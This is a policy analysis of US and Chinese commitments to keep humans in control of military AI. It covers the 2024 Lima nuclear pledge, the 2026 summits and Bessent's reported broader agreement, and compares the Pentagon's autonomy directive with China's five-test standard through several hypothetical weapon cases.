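# Extending US–China commitments on human control of AI from nuclear weapons to other military uses

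## What the United States and China have agreed about military AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and both are building it into their armed forces to help analyze intelligence, recommend targets and steer weapons. Their governments have published one specific joint commitment on its military use. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Donald Trump and Xi had made a far broader agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved, but neither government appears to have put that in writing.

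The nuclear pledge could in principle extend to other military uses of AI: cyber operations, conventional autonomous weapons (which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action), software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft. How far an extension would have to go depends on what the two governments have already promised, how they worded it, and on whose authority they promised it. The record is short, and much of it consists of the two governments' separate accounts of the same meeting.

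### From Geneva to Busan, 2024–2025

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, as researchers at Fudan University recount, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the agenda only in general terms, as the risks of the technology, mechanisms for global governance and issues of mutual concern. Sun Chenghao, who wrote the chapter on cooperation, credits the Geneva round with making AI a standing item between the two governments but mentions no agreed wording. The round therefore counts as the start of official contact rather than as a commitment.

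The commitment came six months later in Lima. The White House published it in its readout, the summary that a government issues after a leaders' meeting. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the two countries' agreement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the readout, the leaders also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI in general and to develop it prudently and responsibly. This second statement names no weapon or decision, so nobody could point to an act that would break it.

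The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out most of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. A government could let AI sift satellite warnings or draft options for its president and still keep the pledge, as long as a person made the final choice. Sun paraphrases the commitment more broadly, as a principle that nuclear weapons always remain under human control. But in the same chapter Sun calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic, which suggests that the paraphrase does not imply a wider obligation.

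Trump returned to office in January 2025 and next met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. Sun reports that both sides said afterwards that they would continue to advance mutually beneficial cooperation in AI. Sun takes this as a sign that Washington's interest in talking to China about AI survives a change of party. The events of 2026 support Sun's view as far as the talks are concerned, but the Busan meeting does not show whether the new administration considered itself bound by Biden's sentence on nuclear weapons.

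### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Malay Mail, 2026). On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Hong Kong's The Standard, in *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, described this as confirmation of Bessent's earlier remarks. Guo did confirm the talks, but in the remarks Xinhua carried he did not adopt the term "protocol" or the stated purpose of keeping models from non-state actors.

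The two governments did not meet until September. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the meeting would be the two countries' first dialogue on AI under Trump. Just before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the United States proposed what the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

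The visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted by Lonergan, the two countries agreed to establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to occur "by November 2026", and to form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The seventh item in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), contains the same two steps in almost the same words, but it refers to "AI" instead of "SI" and schedules the next exchange "in" November.

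"Super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI since September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term. A few hours later, the Chinese ministry still used its own term. Neither list contains a definition. The two sides differ only in wording if SI is just a new name for AI. But if it means only the most capable systems, the American version of the channel could exclude an accident with a fairly simple autonomous drone that the Chinese version would include.

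Neither government mentioned weapons in its item on AI. The Chinese ministry dealt with military matters in a closing paragraph, reporting that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise treated the military work and the AI channel as separate results of the summit.

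The phrase "human control" reappeared in September, but only in a Chinese document. The Chinese government's readout of the Xi–Trump meeting, which Lonergan quotes, affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan sees an echo of the Lima statement, but that statement concerned human control over a decision, while the September phrase concerns control over a technology. Under the Lima wording, one can ask of any nuclear launch whether a person decided on it. The September wording offers no comparable test for a missile battery or targeting software.

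Arms control agreements limit which weapons states may have or how they may use them, while confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel in the September package as confidence-building measures because they do not restrain either country's AI development, do not change the balance of power and have no means of enforcement or verification. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, observed on 25 September that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet came out later but hardly changes that judgement, since the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for communication.

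The Lima pledge has features of both of Lonergan's categories. It restricts conduct, as arms control does, but it is voluntary and unverified, like a confidence-building measure. Any wider pledge on human control would probably also combine the two.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Bessent raised expectations for the next summit in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to the Straits Times report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The phrase again does not mention military uses. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and held a three-way meeting with President Vladimir Putin of Russia the same day.

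Three records of what the leaders agreed matter here. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters dispatch, covers Bessent's interview. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website, gives the Chinese account of the bilateral meeting. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains the full text of the declaration from the three-way meeting.

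| Record | Form | Wording on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | Spoken, by one member of the US cabinet | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"; SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" |
| Chinese account of the Trump–Xi meeting, 19 November | Written, one government | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xi's words, in paraphrase) |
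| China–Russia–US declaration, 19 November | Written, three governments | None |

Bessent's wording changed during the interview. He first referred to "any" military decision, immediately narrowed this to "major military actions", and later said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a single target, while the last could leave everything after the launch to machines. Bessent did not define "major", and it is not known which of the three versions, if any, the presidents had discussed.

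The Chinese account distinguishes more clearly between what the two sides agreed and what Xi said. Xinhua reports only one outcome of the meeting as agreed by both sides, a plan of action for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". It attributes the passage on AI to Xi, alongside his remarks on trade and Taiwan. Xinhua records no reply from Trump on AI and no reference to armed forces. A reader with only this text would conclude that Xi had repeated the September formula.

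No written American account of the bilateral meeting has surfaced to compare with it, though the White House did publish the three-way declaration, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Only press reports describe Trump's own view, and they differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, but this is a news aggregator's summary and thus weak evidence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, emphasized the two presidents' differences in its headline.

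The declaration has four short paragraphs, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the last, the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. None of the paragraphs mentions AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, called the document symbolic and noted that it contained no arms-control commitments or time frame for the dialogue.

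Five months before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Sun had suggested two ways to widen the Lima pledge: bringing in other nuclear powers, including Russia, and applying the principle to further "strategic systems with high deterrence potential", once experts had identified those systems in a Track 2 dialogue. (Track 2 means unofficial talks between experts and former officials; Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019.) In Shenzhen the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers approved a paragraph about nuclear risk, and one more clause would have brought Russia into the pledge. A four-paragraph text leaves out a great deal, and the omission does not cancel what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. But the three governments either did not try to include the principle or could not agree on it. Bessent's version of the bilateral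 talks would go well beyond Sun's second suggestion, to all major military action, without the preparatory work that Sun thought necessary.

### The standing of an unwritten agreement

Unwritten agreements can be binding under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 applies to written agreements but does not affect the legal force of unwritten ones. An unwritten agreement still requires both parties to accept that they made it, and so far only one has spoken. Bessent also did not describe a legal obligation. At most, the interview is evidence of a political understanding between two presidents, similar in type to the Lima pledge but without a published text that outsiders can quote to hold both governments to it.

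Treasury Secretary Bessent was well placed to know what happened, since he had led the AI talks with He Lifeng and had just returned from the summit. But he runs neither the armed forces nor nuclear policy, and he was presenting the agreement as one of the major achievements of the president's trip. The interview is therefore fair evidence of what the Trump administration wants others to think it accepted. Anyone can quote it back to Washington, but it contains nothing they could quote to Beijing.

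In May, too, Bessent announced something on CNBC that was not in any document, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the core of it within five days. No official Chinese confirmation or denial came to light in the two weeks after the November interview. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the agreement would work. Beijing may see no reason to contradict a claim that is consistent with Xi's general remarks about human control. Or Xi may have spoken about human control only in general terms, and the American side took him to mean military AI. The published texts fit the second explanation slightly better, since the Chinese wording barely changed between September and November, but they cannot settle the matter.

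The SI Dialogue is the obvious place to turn the claim into agreed language, but by early December there was no public record that it had met. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) listed the November session as still to come and noted that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

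## Why the nuclear pledge was possible, and what carries over

The hope of extending the Lima pledge rests on an argument from precedent:

1. The United States and China both feared that a machine might start a nuclear war.
2. Because of that fear, they agreed on a limit for the gravest case.
3. The reasons for the limit also hold for other military uses of AI.
4. The two governments can therefore extend the limit to those uses.

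The argument fails mainly because it assumes that the reasons for the nuclear pledge also apply to other military uses of AI. Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither wanted to give up that control, and automating the decision offered their armed forces little. In most other military uses of AI, both armed forces want the advantages of automation.

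### Did the two sides share a fear?

The fear had some basis in history. In November 1979 a training tape ran by mistake on an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a June 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data as a real attack. Only someone who could look beyond the sensor data would recognize the alarm as false. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* recounts that in September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five American missiles to be false and held off reporting it to his superiors.

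But there is little evidence that such memories led the two presidents to the pledge. According to the Texas article, nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) concludes that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered handing the decision to AI.

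Both men had a personal stake in keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, because automation would have reduced their own power. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and Xi holds that post. In the United States, the authority belongs to the president.

Their armed forces had no strong reason to want automation either. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners choose in advance, so there is no rapid cycle of finding, striking and rechecking moving targets for AI to speed up. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. These requests were all public, and the PLA would presumably keep its most sensitive ones secret, so the finding is suggestive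 at best.

Each government could still have worried about the other. Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilizing. A promise can ease that worry without requiring the state that makes it to do anything differently. US officials spent much of 2024 asking Beijing for a statement that would require no change in anyone's forces, probably more because they worried about China than because they feared their own machines.

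### China's position before Lima

In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons and that France and Britain had done the same. He said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. The News International reported that China's defence ministry did not immediately respond.

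In September, a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI adopted a non-binding document that promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". About 60 of the 100 countries present endorsed it, but China still did not. The White House had already disclosed that China refused to make such a commitment, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Experts told GZERO that China had signaled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided saying so officially and directly about nuclear weapons.

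In their July 2024 article in The Diplomat, Mathew Jie Sheng Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong suggested two reasons for China's reluctance to sign. The United States had already committed itself publicly, so a Chinese signature might have looked like giving in to an American position, and American restrictions on AI chips may have led Beijing to hold out for concessions. Both reasons are conjecture, though they fit China's conduct up to September.

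Yeo and Jeong called a formal pact on keeping humans in the loop "highly implausible". Four months later, the two presidents made their statement in Lima. The forecast was too pessimistic but not exactly wrong, because an affirmation in a summit readout is much less than a formal pact. Yeo and Jeong also suggested a fallback, in which negotiators could begin with human control over some steps in the nuclear process rather than all of them. In their example, the United States would guarantee full human control of its nuclear targeting, and China would guarantee a human role in the final decision. The Lima statement covered the final decision for both countries but left out targeting.

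Xi may have accepted in November something close to what China had declined in September because the Lima statement refers to one decision, whereas the Seoul document referred to "all actions". But the setting had also changed, from a conference of 100 countries to a meeting of two presidents, and the public record does not show which change mattered more. Washington also had difficulty with the broad wording. Shanahan notes that the draft of the State Department's Political Declaration on military AI contained a similar clause on nuclear weapons, and that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

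### How little the pledge covers

The Lima pledge applies only to the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the warnings and options that come before that decision, or the people who authenticate and carry out the order afterwards. China's account of the pledge is no broader, referring to "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, went much further. It committed the US to keeping a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers early warning and the preparation of options, and "executing" covers the orders that follow. The commitment also applies to decisions to end nuclear use, which the Lima wording omits. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, none of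 the other four recognized nuclear-weapon states had made this official policy before.

It is unclear how firmly the 2022 sentence still stands. The Trump administration has not written a new posture review, choosing a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, which dates from 2018, "was very good". In June Trump replaced the Biden administration's main memorandum on AI in national security and rescinded the accompanying guidance. The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that commanders can control and correct, but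 its public part does not mention nuclear weapons.

Congress has put some of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) and reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the checks on whether an order is genuine and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The law thus protects the stages after the president's choice, which the Lima pledge leaves out. It is permissive about the stages before that choice, and even describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early warning networks.

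In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter language for the next defense bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The bill was not yet law when a negotiated text was released in early December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). So even in the United States, which asked other countries to follow its example, the firmest rules cover the final decision and the order that follows. Legislators have left much of the earlier process open.

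### A human decision on a machine's evidence

Critics of the pledge say that keeping a human in the loop does not remove AI's influence on nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical extreme case in which a fully automated chain starts with satellite data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader makes the decision, so the state has kept the pledge. But the leader knows only what the system has supplied, and people tend to trust such output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

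Shanahan thinks the more likely danger lies outside the nuclear system. Armed forces are adding AI to conventional sensors, intelligence analysis and planning, and the results can reach nuclear decision-makers without any label showing where they came from. Several reports could then repeat an error from an image-recognition program or a chatbot's summary and appear to confirm it independently. A rule about nuclear launch would not cover these uses of AI.

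Critics and defenders have offered several replies, the simplest of which is to ask for "meaningful" human control. The Texas article favors this wording, even without a strict definition, because it makes governments say what the person is supposed to do. Shanahan would also require American analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball (2026) proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI, and that automated "firebreaks" stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

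Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that Washington and Beijing should build on the Lima pledge by agreeing on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for example less than 1 in 10 million per year, and leaving each state to decide how to stay below it. The method comes from the regulation of nuclear power plants. Engineers start with a fault, such as an AI system generating false threat data, and estimate how likely each safeguard is to miss it. They multiply these probabilities to get the risk from that fault, then do the same for every other fault they can identify.

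Some invented numbers show the appeal of the method. Suppose that false threat data appear once in 100 years, that backup systems miss the error in 1 case out of 100, and that human operators then miss it in 1 case out of 1,000. The yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 10 million. If the operators instead believe the machine half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times higher, even though both systems have a human in the loop. But the result depends mostly on how people behave under pressure, and Saltini and Pan concede that the method has trouble with human and organizational factors and that confident estimates may be impossible.

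Others question whether removing AI's influence is desirable. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use AI to understand how a conflict might escalate. Despite his warnings, Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and make warheads safer. A pledge to keep AI out of everything that informs a president would rule out these benefits, and neither government is likely to sign it.

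The pledge rules out a launch that no human has decided on, but the critics are right that it does little to prevent a human from launching on bad information. This limitation matters for any extension because, with software that recommends targets, the whole concern is its influence on a human decision. Copying the Lima sentence would not change how such software is used, since a person already makes the formal decision.

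### A cheap promise or a first limit

AI Frontiers calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic" and instead favors limits on hypersonic missiles, which shorten the time leaders have to respond. In an interview described in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens asked whether nuclear states' commitments were credible or merely "temporary and tactical", given how hard it is to check what AI does in nuclear command.

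Shanahan, by contrast, calls the pledge an inflection point. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp had argued for such a commitment in earlier work, and a 2026 follow-up in War on the Rocks calls China's agreement "a valuable first step". The solid fact behind these judgements is that, within about six months of the American request, Beijing went from withholding a statement to making one at presidential level.

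The claim that the pledge opened a channel is harder to support. Officials had already met in Geneva six months before Lima. After Lima, the two governments held no formal AI dialogue until September 2026, and what they announced on AI then did not mention weapons. Kimball wrote that same month that the nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how to put the principle into practice, and had no agreed definitions or means of accountability.

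A promise that is easy to keep today may become harder to keep. An AI Frontiers article maintains that leaders will never give up the launch decision, but it also reports that hypersonic weapons could cut the time for that decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Having less time gives a president more reason to rely on a machine. Shanahan expects that without agreements or norms, states will become more likely to bring AI into nuclear command. In that case, a commitment made before anyone was tempted could be useful, because a government that wanted to break it would have to go back on its own president's public word.

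So far the pledge has changed what China is willing to state publicly, and there is no sign that it has changed what either country builds. It is a precedent for jointly renouncing something neither side wanted, but much weaker evidence about whether they would renounce something useful.

### Comparing the nuclear case with the candidates

Five conditions made the Lima pledge easy. A nuclear war started by a machine would be a catastrophe for both countries. Automating the launch decision offered little military gain, and the leaders wanted to keep that decision for themselves. The pledge had to cover only one identifiable decision. Neither country demanded verification, a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

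These conditions depend on one another. The two governments could do without verification largely because neither had much to gain by cheating. Where automation does give an advantage, each side has to consider whether the other is secretly automating. The table compares the four main candidates for an extension, and its entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Condition | AI-run cyberattacks | Conventional autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems | Peacetime encounters |
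|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic stakes for both | Yes, if the target is nuclear command; otherwise seldom | Seldom from one weapon; possible through escalation | Depends on the decision they inform | Low at first; possible through escalation |
| Little military gain from automation | No | No | No | Partly: a fast reaction helps in a fight, but neither side gains from a collision |
| Leaders unwilling to give up the decision | Probably, for attacks on nuclear command | No; lower commanders already make most such decisions | Formally yes, but software shapes the choice | Partly; crews must act on the spot |
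| One identifiable decision | Only if limited to authorizing attacks on certain targets | No; activation, target selection and firing may all be separate | No; many small contributions | No, but each side can observe the other's conduct |
| No demand for verification | Unlikely; attackers work in secret | Unlikely; cheating would pay | Unlikely; outsiders cannot see the software at work | More likely, because much of the conduct is visible |

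None of the four meets all the conditions, and the one most often unmet is that AI control should bring no military gain. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) made this point within days of the Lima meeting. Armed forces want the quicker response that autonomous weapons offer, so a country that renounced them would give up an advantage without the fear of nuclear war to justify doing so. The Senate committee's draft bill of June 2026 supports this point. It categorically bans AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, and asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using them.

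Decision-support systems, which propose targets or recommend actions but do not fire, are already too useful for either side to give up lightly. AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, in a campaign that used AI to track forces and sort potential targets. There is also no single moment in the use of these systems that the two sides could specify in a pledge.

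Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems come closest to the Lima case. According to the Congressional Research Service, US defense officials have said that an attack on these systems would be highly escalatory. A president would probably want to authorize one personally. But some American missile warning radars serve missile defense as well as nuclear command, so the two governments might disagree about which systems a promise protected. A promise about peacetime encounters between ships or aircraft would be easier to make without formal verification, because a captain can see whether an unmanned vessel keeps its distance.

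Leaders' wish to stay in charge may not lead them to extend the nuclear pledge to other military uses. According to AI Frontiers, the PLA wants AI partly so that Beijing can direct military operations itself. A pledge of human control would suit a leader who wants the final say, but such a leader might also trust an obedient machine more than an independent-minded officer. Xi's interest in keeping control for himself therefore does not guarantee that he wants to leave decisions to the humans below him.

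The conditions carry over better to larger decisions than to particular weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* proposed widening the American policy on human control to "all strategic decisions about escalating the level of violence permitted in a theater". Under this proposal, AI might select a target but would never decide whether to start a war. That decision has grave stakes, national leaders guard it closely, and they would gain little by automating it. It is less distinct than a nuclear launch, though, because wars can grow out of many small steps.

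Bessent's narrowest account of the Shenzhen talks is close to this idea: nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. The two governments could probably agree to this for the same reasons they agreed in Lima, but it would have the same gap. Once a president had approved an operation, the promise would still allow machines to choose every target in it.

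## What human control means outside nuclear weapons

A rule requiring human control could be so loose that a president's approval of an operation would satisfy it, or so strict that a person must approve every shot, which would prohibit warships' automatic defenses against missiles. The written US and Chinese standards for weapons fall between the two. The US standard is mostly a procedure for designing and approving weapons, while the Chinese standard describes a weapon so extreme that few armed forces would want it.

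### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack in terms of a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved once the system is running.

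According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon calls a weapon "autonomous" (out of the loop) if it can attack without further human action, and "human-supervised" (on the loop) if a person monitors it and can halt it. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, which roughly matches in the loop.

The match is only rough because the loop terms don't specify which decision the person makes. A pilot who picks out an enemy ship and fires a homing missile at it has chosen the target but has no part in the missile's final approach. The Pentagon counts the missile as semi-autonomous, even though nobody is in the loop during that approach. The terms also don't specify how much time the person has, so someone with three seconds to stop an attack counts as on the loop, just as someone with ten minutes does.

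### The American standard

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive uses the term "judgment" rather than "control", which according to the Congressional Research Service (2026) means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously". The standard does not require a human in the loop, and US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

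The directive does limit their design. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

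Most autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that realistic testing is planned, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. For the second review, before the armed forces put the weapon into use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials look for evidence that the controls, training and tactics work in practice.

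Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend ships, bases or unmanned vehicles against missiles and other incoming equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive as a whole does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons, so it largely excludes cyber operations and decision-support software, two of the main candidates for a wider US–China pledge.

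The directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and told the Pentagon to review it every year after that, according to the White House. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon must by law notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but it need not tell the public. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop.

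That same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment," a standard that Liang reports has lacked a clear definition. The draft would require that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. It would also write the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon could not later drop it by rewriting its own directive.

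### The Chinese standard

China's diplomats use the word "control." AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control. Two working papers that China submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons suggest that its position is less strict than the American one, even though its wording sounds stricter.

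China's 2018 paper lists five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, and its 2022 paper uses the same five to describe weapons that are "unacceptable":

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the whole process of carrying out the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
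4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what humans expected.

On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five tests. An engineer can therefore keep a weapon outside the ban by adding an off switch, limiting it to one type of target, or freezing its software before launch. The fourth test requires indiscriminate effects, and the law of armed conflict already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so that test alone means China's ban would add almost nothing to existing law. Militaries also probably have little reason to want a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks their own side as readily as the enemy.

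The 2022 paper also describes an acceptable class, for which China sets stricter requirements. Acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but always remain under human control, which means that people can suspend them at any time and that they comply with the law of armed conflict. Many weapons fit neither class. For example, a missile that reliably attacks only tanks but cannot be recalled falls outside the unacceptable class because it discriminates between targets, and outside the acceptable class because nobody can suspend it. The paper does not explain what a state should do with such a weapon.

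China would in principle prohibit one class of weapon outright, while the United States would prohibit none. But the Pentagon's rules constrain more weapons in practice, because they cover ordinary weapons that an army might actually buy. Under those rules, named officials can also refuse to approve a weapon. The Chinese papers are negotiating positions and do not show what the PLA requires of its own weapons.

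### Four test cases

The table assesses four hypothetical cases against both standards and against Bessent's statement that advanced AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". In each case, the weapons work as designed and their users otherwise obey the law of armed conflict.

| Case | Pentagon directive | China's five tests | "Major military actions" | Do the standards agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
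| A loitering munition sent to search an area | Allowed, usually after senior review | Not unacceptable | Probably too small to count | Yes on the result, no on the procedure |
| A swarm of 200 drones approved by one order | Allowed; review depends on how the order defines the targets | Not unacceptable if someone can stop it | Unclear | Only the two written standards |
| A ship's missile defence on automatic | Allowed without senior review | Not unacceptable | Probably not covered | Yes |
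| A target list approved at 20 seconds a name | Mostly outside the directive | Not a weapon | Satisfied, since a person approves | Yes, because none of them addresses the problem |

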